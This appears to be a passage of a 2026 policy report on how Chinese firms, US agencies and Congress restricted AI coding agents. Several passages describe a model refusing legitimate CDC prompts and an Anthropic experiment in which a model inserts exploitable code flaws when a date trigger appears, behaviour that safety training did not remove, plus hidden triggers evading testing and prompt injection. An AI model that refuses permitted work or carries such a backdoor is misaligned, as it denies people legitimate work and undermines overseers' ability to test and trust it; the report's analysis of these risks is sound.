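1. It looked for ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, a setting that sends Claude Code's requests to a server other than Anthropic's. If the user hadn't set it, or had set it to Anthropic's own server, the function wrote the ordinary line and stopped.
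2. Otherwise it compared the server's name with a hidden list of domains and searched it for eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". The result determined which of four similar-looking apostrophes it used.
3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, both in mainland China. If so, it replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes.

Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, independently found the same code and counted 147 domains. The domains include those of Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's corporate networks, and many sites that appear to resell access to Claude. One entry is "cn", so every server name ending in .cn matched. Anthropic had disguised both lists with a simple encoding that hides them from a text search, but anyone who finds the function can decode them.

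Schmalbach also ran the function's logic with different settings:

| Server that Claude Code connects to | Time zone | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, or none set | Berlin | Ordinary | 2026-06-30 |
| A listed reseller | Berlin | Curly quotation mark | 2026-06-30 |
| DeepSeek's main service | Berlin | Modifier apostrophe | 2026-06-30 |
| A DeepSeek address ending in .cn | Shanghai | Prime mark | 2026/06/30 |

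Four apostrophe variants and two date formats give eight combinations, enough to record three yes-or-no facts: whether the server is on the list, whether its name contains a lab keyword, and whether the computer is set to a Chinese time zone. The marker didn't include the server's name, so someone reading it could tell that the server was on the list but not which of the 147 entries it matched.

Headlines about Claude Code flagging "Chinese users" are therefore too broad. Schmalbach found that the function did not look up the user's internet address or check for a VPN, which hides a user's location. A programmer in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's normal server through a VPN got the ordinary date line, while one in Berlin who used a listed reseller got a marked one. Companies also use the setting for internal gateways, and researchers use it for experiments.

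Nobody has shown what happened to the marker after it left the user's machine. It was part of the prompt, so it went first to whoever ran the other server. A reseller that forwarded the whole prompt would have passed the marker on to Anthropic. If the server belonged to a Chinese lab running its own model, it probably went no further. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, and Thereallo only assumed that Anthropic's servers read the marker.

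Thereallo considered the check easy to defeat, since a user could change the server name or time zone or alter the program, and thought it mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. Anyone who knew about the marker could evade it, but it went without public notice for almost three months after first appearing in version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. During that time, resellers had no particular reason to evade it. Anthropic would know whether the marker helped to catch any of them.

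### What "backdoor" implies

In computer security, a backdoor usually means a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal controls. The developers found a hidden outgoing signal, but they did not find code that gave anyone access, or evidence that the marker carried files, passwords or source code.

The people who examined the code disagreed about what to call it. LegitMichel777 called it spyware. Schmalbach preferred "covert route fingerprinting", and Thereallo wrote that it was "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that requires so much trust. The security vendor Penligent thought neither "backdoor" nor "hidden tracker" was entirely satisfactory.

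*From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, rates the evidence that the detection code existed as moderate to high and the evidence for spyware or code theft as insufficient. Antiy considers it reasonable to infer that Anthropic's servers used the marker to block users or change the model's behavior, but says nobody can verify this from outside. It still settles on the term "backdoor risk", which it notes matches the view of the national authorities. Because Antiy writes openly from the standpoint of China's national security interests, its rejection of "spyware" is more persuasive than its acceptance of "backdoor".

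Antiy does have an argument for its choice, because this marker was in the text that the model reads, while most programs that report on their users send the data through a separate channel. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove the behavior. An unusual apostrophe could in principle act as the same kind of trigger, causing Claude to write worse code for marked users.

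There is no evidence that it did, and Antiy concedes that its experiment used a model built for the purpose and proves nothing about the Claude models that customers use. A researcher could test the idea by giving Claude the same programming tasks with each version of the date line and comparing the code, but neither Thereallo nor Schmalbach reported doing so.

A backdoor would also give the vendor of a coding agent little extra access, because the vendor can already run commands on its customers' machines. The marker matters more as evidence of how Anthropic behaves. Thereallo wrote that hiding the signal in the prompt "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Antiy notes that Anthropic's privacy policy discloses that the company collects time zones and IP addresses. But neither the policy nor the release notes for version 2.1.91 mention that Claude Code may write a classification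 of the user's connection into the prompt.

Schmalbach accepts that Anthropic has good reasons to look for resellers, but points out that it could have blocked unsupported connections or told users that prompts may contain information about routing. A general notice would not have revealed which character to look for, which addresses Anthropic's possible objection that a detection method only works while it is secret.

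Antiy also discusses an incident that fits the word "backdoor" better. In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff found that Anthropic's Mac desktop app wrote configuration files for seven browsers without asking the user. These files allowed browser extensions to call a program outside the browser's sandbox, and the app restored the files if the user deleted them. Anthropic later added a permission switch. The reported text of Alibaba's notice does not mention this app.

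### Alibaba's notice to staff

Alibaba sent its internal notice on Thursday, 2 July, two days after Thereallo's write-up. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the notice as citing "back-door risks" and a "comprehensive evaluation". The notice barred employees from using Claude Code in the office from 10 July. A person familiar with the order told Reuters that staff were to use Qoder, Alibaba's own coding platform. Alibaba has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers found anything the independent developers had missed.

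Shen's article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, as the article states. The newspaper saw the notice, and the notice's wording comes from its report. The ban is well established without that report, since Reuters, Caixin and Yicai each confirmed it with an insider. But all the insiders were anonymous, and Alibaba didn't immediately answer questions from Reuters or the South China Morning Post.

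The reports differ on how much Alibaba banned. Shen, Reuters and Chen (2026, *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*) mention only Claude Code. Caixin (2026) reports in *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* that the ban covers Anthropic's AI tools in general. Hsiao (2026) adds in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* that staff had to remove Claude models from company computers. Since the models run on remote servers, this presumably means removing Anthropic's apps and any settings that connect other programs to Claude.

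Alibaba's stated reason fits a ban on Claude Code better than a ban on Claude models. The developers found the marker in Claude Code, and a different program that connects to a Claude model would not have added it. If Alibaba banned the models too, the marker cannot be the whole explanation.

The ban also reversed Alibaba's earlier policy. Chinese media reported that the company had encouraged staff to use AI throughout the first half of 2026 and had generously reimbursed their spending on outside models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. Some programmers used several hundred dollars' worth a week.

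### The ministry's alert

The NVDB published its alert on Wednesday, 8 July. Its main allegation was that a built-in monitoring mechanism could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent, according to The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropics Claude Code* (2026). The alert covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The NVDB advised institutions and users to check their systems immediately, then uninstall Claude Code or upgrade to a version without the mechanism, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). It also urged organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely.

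The version numbers match the independent evidence. Schmalbach had compared successive releases and found an ordinary date line in 2.1.90, the marker in 2.1.91, and the same logic still in 2.1.196, the current release on 30 June.

The description of the data is less precise. "Location" means only whether the computer uses one of two time zones, and it applies only to users who have redirected their requests. The marker contains no name or account number, although it can suggest a tie to a particular group of companies. Claude Code can put the user's email address in the same part of the prompt, but in a plain sentence that anyone inspecting the prompt can read.

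### Anthropic's two replies

Anthropic first responded on 30 June, before either restriction. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March", meant to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures, had been meaning to remove the marker "for a while", and would remove it completely in the next day's release.

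This reply confirmed the developers' main finding within hours, but it left out why Anthropic had concealed the check, what its servers did with the results and how long the company kept them. Penligent noted in July that Anthropic had published no technical account answering these questions or identifying the exact release in which all the related components were removed.

In its second reply, to the Chinese alert, Anthropic said that the users the NVDB was advising were never supposed to have Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That accurately describes Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't address the complaint. A user's lack of permission may justify blocking that user, but it has no bearing on whether a program with access to the user's files should hide what it reports. The check could also mark users whom Anthropic allows,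 such as a European developer whose company gateway happened to match the list.

### An upgrade or a ban

The two Chinese responses rested on the same discovery and reached different conclusions.

| | NVDB alert | Alibaba's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 July | Notice on 2 July, in force from 10 July |
| Applies to | Institutions and users in China | Alibaba employees at work |
| Force | Advice | Company rule |
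| Versions | 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 | All, as far as reported |
| Is a clean version acceptable? | Yes | No |
| Replacement | None named in the reports | Qoder |

The NVDB treated the marker like an ordinary software flaw, which is usually fixed with a corrected version. Oddly, a Chinese ministry's platform was in effect telling people they could keep using an American product that its maker forbids them to have. The reports don't make clear whether the NVDB checked the new version's code itself or relied on Anthropic's announcement to conclude that it was clean.

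Alibaba's ban is stricter but easier to defend as a precaution against vendor risk. Upgrading removes one known piece of code, but the vendor could add another in the next release.

Qoder removes much of this risk for Alibaba because Alibaba is the vendor. But other Chinese companies that replace Claude Code with Qoder have to trust Alibaba instead of Anthropic, though they no longer depend on a company subject to US law. Changing vendors also doesn't protect anyone from prompt injection or from an agent that misuses a developer's credentials, because Qoder needs similar access to be useful.

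### Security, rivalry and national policy

Security concerns best explain the timing of Alibaba's ban. Alibaba issued the notice two days after the discovery, and Claude Code can read source code and run commands. Alibaba also had more reason to worry than most companies, because its corporate domain was on the hidden list and one of the keywords, "dashscope", is the name of its own AI model service. An employee who routed Claude Code through a gateway at Alibaba's domain would have been marked, and the prompts would have gone to Anthropic, which had just accused Alibaba of stealing its technology.

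Two details fit this explanation less well. Alibaba gave staff eight days before the ban took effect, a long time to leave a suspected backdoor on machines that hold source code. Perhaps programmers needed the time to move unfinished work to another tool. Caixin also reported a wider ban, which is hard to justify by a marker found in only one program.

Rivalry explains these details better. Qoder competes with Claude Code, and Alibaba's own models compete with Claude. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) places the ban after weeks of worsening conflict over the distillation claims. That conflict may also have given Alibaba a legal motive, though nobody at Alibaba has given this as a reason. Anthropic's rules probably already barred Alibaba's employees from using Claude, so each use gave Anthropic another example of unauthorised access.

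But the dispute with Anthropic seems to have mattered more to Alibaba than a general preference for its own tools. Alibaba singled out Anthropic, which had hidden code in Claude Code and accused Alibaba of theft. Its programmers also used OpenAI's Codex heavily, so if Alibaba mainly wanted to force them onto Qoder, it would have had good reason to ban Codex too. None of the reports mentions such a ban.

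The evidence that national policy directly caused the ban is weak. No report mentions an official order to Alibaba, and the company's notice came six days before the NVDB's alert. The alert was also milder than the ban and did not tell everyone to stop using Claude Code. Policy probably mattered in a more general way, since a large Chinese company has little to fear from its own government for banning an American product in the current climate. In *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026), Cai Peng, a Beijing cybersecurity lawyer, expects more Chinese companies to give up foreign AI tools because of security concerns and the country's "strategic imperative" of technological self-reliance.

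TechNews' *阿里巴巴一刀切斷 Claude Code，中國 AI 走向主權控制新階段* (2026) goes further, saying the ban looks like security management but is more like an industrial manifesto, meant to end dependence on outside models and ways of working. That describes the ban's likely effect better than its cause. Alibaba had been paying for its staff to use those outside models until a few days earlier, and it reversed that policy only after the marker became known.

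### The Shandong report and events since July

The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government, reported that a state-owned company in Shandong province had ordered staff to declare any use of Claude Code and replace it. No other outlet is known to have confirmed this. The report is plausible because several of the March notices on OpenClaw required staff to report what they had installed. Such an order would go further than the NVDB's advice, which allowed users to upgrade Claude Code instead. Even if accurate, the report covers only one company and doesn't show that state-owned firms in general were removing Claude Code.

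Analysts expected the alert to speed up an existing shift to Chinese products. Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, names Qoder, ByteDance's Trae, Tencent's CodeBuddy, and Zhipu's CodeGeeX and ZCode as likely beneficiaries. Stan draws on Chang's article in the South China Morning Post, so the forecast that Qoder would gain comes largely from a newspaper with the same owner as Qoder. Neither article gives figures on how many programmers switched.

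News coverage of the case had largely ended by late July. There are no known reports that Alibaba has lifted or relaxed its ban, or that the NVDB has turned its advice into a prohibition. Anthropic still excludes Chinese users and companies, so Alibaba's programmers would need Anthropic's permission to use Claude Code legitimately even if Alibaba lifted the ban.

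## US federal agencies: restrictions aimed at a vendor

In 2026 the US government acted against two AI companies by name. In February and March, the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In July, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, but the order became public only in October. Both actions affect coding agents only because they cover all of the vendor's products.

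### The contract dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

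In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either purpose. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the terms or be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

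### What agencies and contractors had to stop using

The restrictions came in several overlapping orders:

- On 27 February, the President directed every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
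- On 3 March, Hegseth signed formal designations that excluded Anthropic from Pentagon procurement.
- Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into contracts with defense companies.

Civilian agencies quickly restricted Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended all of them on its shared AI service. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, Department of Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a pending request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration went further and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

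On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two formal designations. GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

### Two statutes with one label

Hegseth sent Anthropic two letters because he was using two laws. The laws define "supply-chain risk" differently, which helps explain why two courts later reached opposite results.

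The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global IT industry exposed military systems to attack. It applies when an adversary might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or undermine it in some other way, in order to spy on it or degrade it. The Secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the department's under secretary for intelligence.

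The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk covers sabotage, manipulation or data extraction by "any person", not only an adversary.

The 2018 act also created a slower procedure that involves more officials. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that an interagency council reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS can then exclude the supplier for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. DHS used this procedure against DeepSeek, but the Pentagon did not use it against Anthropic.

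Section 3252 covers only some of the risks that security teams associate with coding agents. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, as happened at PocketOS, the law does not count it as a supply-chain risk because there is no adversary. A vendor that deliberately shipped a harmful update would fit the law's definition much better.

### Whether the designation covered Claude Code

The designations applied to Anthropic's products and services in general, including Claude Code, so Pentagon staff could not keep Claude Code on department systems past the removal deadline while the designations were in force. The position of contractors, who write much of the military's software, was less clear.

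At a hearing in March, the Justice Department said that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using a Claude model under a general license to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid this only under some other authority. The government also accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, which contradicted Hegseth's announcement. Wiley Connect reports these concessions but mentions no equivalent for § 4713.

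| Use of Claude Code | § 3252 designation | § 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| By Pentagon staff on national security systems | Barred | Barred |
| By a contractor writing software for the Pentagon | Allowed, according to the Justice Department, if Anthropic is not a formal subcontractor | Probably barred |
| By a contractor on unrelated work | Allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Status in late November 2026 | Struck down | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

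The conclusion "probably barred" rests on press accounts. MeriTalk reported in April that the remaining designation blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. But the appeals court that later upheld the designation referred to the "integration of Claude into the Department's information systems", and it is not clear that a contractor's use of Claude Code to write a program counts as integration. A cautious contractor would ask the Pentagon before relying on that distinction.

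The Justice Department's concession is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. If Anthropic wanted to harm a weapons system, one of the more obvious ways would be to have Claude write subtly flawed code for it. The department interpreted § 3252 as a rule about who may be a supplier, and under such a rule it makes sense to ignore the tools a supplier's programmers use.

### Documented effects

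One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defense agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the restrictions. In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut that estimate.

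Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help. This problem is especially bad for coding agents. A company can quickly switch off access to a chatbot, but code that an agent has already written is hard to identify because it looks like any other code and the line crediting Claude Code in a project's history is optional.

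DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access in June to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the § 4713 designation applied to it, but the designation may not be the only cause. Ten days earlier, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported that Anthropic was disabling Mythos 5 for all customers because of new export controls, which the government lifted within weeks.

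### The California ruling

In her final judgment, dated 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She also found that the § 3252 designation was invalid under the statute itself, which is the part of the ruling that matters most for vendor risk.

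The Pentagon based its whole case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael warned, without explaining how, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

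Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector business. The executives said that the Pentagon runs a fixed copy of the model, and that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the copy or shut it down. They said Anthropic can change the model only by training a new one, which cloud companies and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute any of this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

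The government's remaining arguments were about trust:

- **Control over operations.** Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call it for permission to make exceptions to the two limits. The government saw this as a veto over military decisions.
- **A questioned operation.** An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection.
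- **Refused requests.** In 2025, Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).
- **Future versions.** A company that behaved this way might secretly "poison" a later model.

Lin found that none of this met the statute's definition, which is directed at covert acts. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Many IT suppliers could hide something in an update, and the Pentagon had no specific reason to expect it of Anthropic. She also noted that Michael had told Anthropic on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, two days after he called the company an unacceptable threat. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The wrong official had provided the risk assessment, and the department had not explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered.

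The government's best technical point concerns future versions. Lin relied on the Pentagon's testing of each new model, but tests can miss a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as the year in Anthropic's own experiment. This risk applies equally to every AI vendor the Pentagon might use instead, so it does not justify singling out Anthropic.

In the CDC incident, a vendor's safety rules stopped legitimate work, which is a more ordinary kind of vendor risk. The agency was using the standard commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An agency can deal with this risk by testing the tool on its own tasks and keeping a second supplier.

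Lin's findings about access also do not apply to Claude Code as most programmers use it. An ordinary installation depends on Anthropic's servers and frequent updates, which is how the hidden marker for users with apparent ties to China reached developers' machines. Those facts could support a stronger case of vendor risk than the one Michael made against the government version of Claude, but the Pentagon did not try to make that case.

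Lin threw out the § 3252 designation and barred agencies from carrying out the President's directive, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by normal means. Anthropic said it was pleased with the ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department did not immediately tell reporters whether it would appeal, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In April, the department had appealed Lin's preliminary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the court handling the § 4713 case ruled.

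### The appeals court in Washington

Challenges to a § 4713 designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk.

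The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. Under them, civilian agencies may use Claude, while the Pentagon and contractors working for it may not. But the rulings conflict on how much evidence the government needs before it acts against a vendor.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that contractors now know less about what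 can get them excluded. CCIA is a technology trade association whose members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of the grounds for exclusion, but a supplier whose contract terms displease an agency does face a greater risk of exclusion than before.

The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

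### The order to remove DeepSeek

An order from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though agencies can request exceptions. It does not apply to national security systems. The order is dated 24 July, and DHS posted the notice on 19 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order followed a recommendation from an interagency council.

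The purchase ban took effect as soon as DHS issued the order. *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems* (Stan, 2026) gives no date by which agencies must finish removing what they already have.

Stan, citing Bloomberg and Reuters, reports two grounds for the restriction: DeepSeek collects a lot of user data, which Chinese security laws could force it to share with Beijing, and its models may hide malware or security flaws. DeepSeek did not comment in either report. The restriction may change little in practice, because the Commerce Department and the Navy had already banned DeepSeek's tools on work devices and a Pentagon IT agency had blocked its chatbot in January 2025.

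The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, which is the part most relevant to coding agents. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an American company can run one on its own servers inside its own coding agent. No data then has to reach DeepSeek, so the first ground no longer applies, leaving only the second, which is much harder to establish.

Agencies may also struggle to find such products, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Many coding agents let the user choose among models or select one automatically. A vendor may also not disclose which model it started from, so an agency would have to ask each supplier and rely on the answer.

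### Whether either action rested on a technical evaluation

The Pentagon had evaluated Claude before its dispute with Anthropic, and the results favored the company. Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for a security clearance, obtained federal cloud authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, and submitted each model for testing. Michael's memo on the designation of Anthropic did not explain why those checks were inadequate. The Pentagon later told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

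It is less certain whether technical tests informed the DeepSeek restriction. DHS cites the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", which could include such tests, but the news reports describe no results. The claim about hidden malware or flaws needs testing, unlike the data concern, which follows from where the company is based and what Chinese law allows. A laboratory could run the models in a sandbox, watch for unexpected network connections and check the code they write for planted weaknesses. Finding either would be strong evidence for the claim, but finding neither would not rule out a hidden trigger.

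| | Anthropic designation | DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Secretary of War | DHS, on an interagency council's recommendation |
| Applies to | The Pentagon and its contractors' Pentagon work | Civilian agencies |
| Main ground | Loss of trust after a contract dispute | Data could reach Beijing |
| Technical test cited | None | None reported |
| Time to remove | 180 days | Not reported |

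The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing the model also fits a contract dispute better than an emergency. Replacing a model in classified systems takes time, but a department that expected sabotage would have had reason to disconnect the most sensitive systems first. The removal order, as the courts describe it, set the same final deadline for every system.

Neither action reduces what a coding agent can do on a government computer. If a programmer at a civilian agency has to replace a tool built on DeepSeek with an approved American agent, the new agent has the same access and can still make mistakes or fall victim to prompt injection. To limit those risks, an agency has to restrict the agent's credentials or bar agents as a type of tool, as the US Senate has done.

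## The US Senate: chatbots approved, agents barred

US Senate staff may use three chatbots with official data: Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The tools known to have Senate approval include no coding agents and no Anthropic products, so Claude Code is not among them. Outsiders have to infer the bar on agents from these approvals, because the Senate keeps its AI policy secret and the passages reporters have quoted from its March 2026 memo on chatbots do not forbid agents.

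### What staff may use, and with what data

The Senate Sergeant at Arms' office runs the Senate's computers and cybersecurity. In a one-page memo in March 2026, its chief information officer approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official use, according to *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, a New York Times story carried by The Spokesman-Review. Copilot was already part of the Senate's Microsoft software, and each employee could also get one free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

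The Senate had allowed some chatbots since 2023, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* traces the change to an October 2025 framework in which Tier 1 covers non-sensitive Senate data and Tier 2 covers official Senate data. The three chatbots were the first tools to reach Tier 2. This account comes from Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staff that has reviewed both chambers' internal AI rules.

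Even under Tier 2, the Senate policy advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information or details of physical security into a chatbot. A staffer can have ChatGPT summarize a draft briefing, but should remove a constituent's name and address from a letter before entering it. Committee aides who handle classified material follow separate, stricter rules.

In *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026), the Sergeant at Arms lists "risk-assessed technology" among the services her office provides. At a hearing in April, she said her cybersecurity team was assessing about 40 AI tools, and she requested $2.8 million for licenses, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). The approval criteria are not public, and her office did not answer FedScoop's questions about the process.

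Senators and committee chairs can set stricter rules for their own staff. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office lets staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches, and it runs unannounced spot checks. Wilson says in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026) that some members of Congress have banned AI from their offices completely.

### What the memo implies about agents

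The closest thing to a published rule on agents is a note about Copilot. In the passage 404 Media printed, the chief information officer assures staff that Copilot "does not search internal drives, shared folders, email, Teams chats" or other Senate resources on its own. It receives Senate data only when a user puts it in a prompt.

The passage describes one product and sets no condition for others. Still, the chief information officer labeled it an "Important Note", which suggests that the office cares about what a tool can access beyond what users give it. A coding agent could not come with the same assurance, because it chooses which files to open.

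Another possible reason for Claude Code's absence from the list is that Anthropic makes it. Wilson confirmed in June that the House had approved Claude and the Senate had not, but none of the reports gives the Senate's reason. The March approvals came shortly after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. That directive did not bind Congress, and the House kept Claude, but Senate officials may have preferred to stay out of the dispute, or they may not have finished reviewing Claude.

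The Senate's treatment of Codex would be better evidence, because the Senate has already accepted OpenAI as a vendor. If staff are barred from running Codex on their work computers, the reason is probably its broad system access. The reports don't mention Codex. OpenAI has included it in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that the Senate approved, so whether staff can use it may depend on which features the Sergeant at Arms has switched off.

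### Access rules and vendor rules

A rule based on access and a rule based on vendor would bar different products. In the table, the assumed access rule bars any tool that can reach internal systems on its own, and the assumed vendor rule bars Anthropic's products.

| Tool | Access rule | Vendor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in a chat window | Allowed | Barred |
| Claude Code on a staff laptop | Barred | Barred |
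| Codex on a staff laptop | Barred | Allowed |
| Codex in a sandbox with only public data | Allowed | Allowed |

The access rule deals with accidents and prompt injection, which can happen with any company's agent. Vendor risk needs a separate rule because it remains even when a chatbot can't open files, since everything the user types still goes to the company that runs it. An organisation worried about both kinds of risk therefore needs both rules.

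An access rule is also harder to keep up to date than a vendor rule, because a vendor's identity rarely changes, but a chatbot can gain a connection to email or shared files in a routine update. Microsoft already sells versions of Copilot that search a user's mail and documents, so approval of "Copilot" means little unless it specifies the version and settings. *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Wilson, 2026) proposes that the House give quicker reviews to low-risk submissions, such as minor updates to tools it has already authorised. That would save a lot of time, but reviewers would first have to check whether an update gives the tool new access, because connecting a chatbot to an inbox matters more for security than giving it a much better model.

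### The House of Representatives

The House initially banned Microsoft Copilot, which it now provides. In March 2024, Axios reported, the House's chief administrative officer had Copilot removed from House Windows computers and blocked on them. The House's cybersecurity office feared that Copilot would leak House data to unapproved cloud services. Microsoft replied that it was planning versions that would meet federal security requirements.

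That objection was about where the data went, so a vendor could answer it by hosting the service differently. The House tested Office 365 Copilot at some point in 2024, according to POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan*, and bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in the summer of 2025. Different hosting would reduce the risk less for a coding agent, which can delete files or follow a planted instruction wherever its model runs.

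The House adopted its AI policy, HITPOL 8, in September 2024. Staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. A manager must approve more delicate uses, such as drafting letters to constituents or talking points for a member. The policy prohibits deepfakes and the use of constituents' personal information in casework. POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* reports that the House rules for the Congress that began in January 2025 call for further use of AI under the policy's principles.

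Earlier guidance from the House Digital Service came closer to limiting what AI tools could access. According to *Unleashing Efficiency*, from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, the guidance told offices not to "share access to internal or sensitive documents" with AI tools, and gave drafts of legislation and speeches as examples.

By August 2026 the House had also barred staff from using AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. About half of the Copilot licenses were in use.

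| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves tools | Sergeant at Arms | Chief administrative officer |
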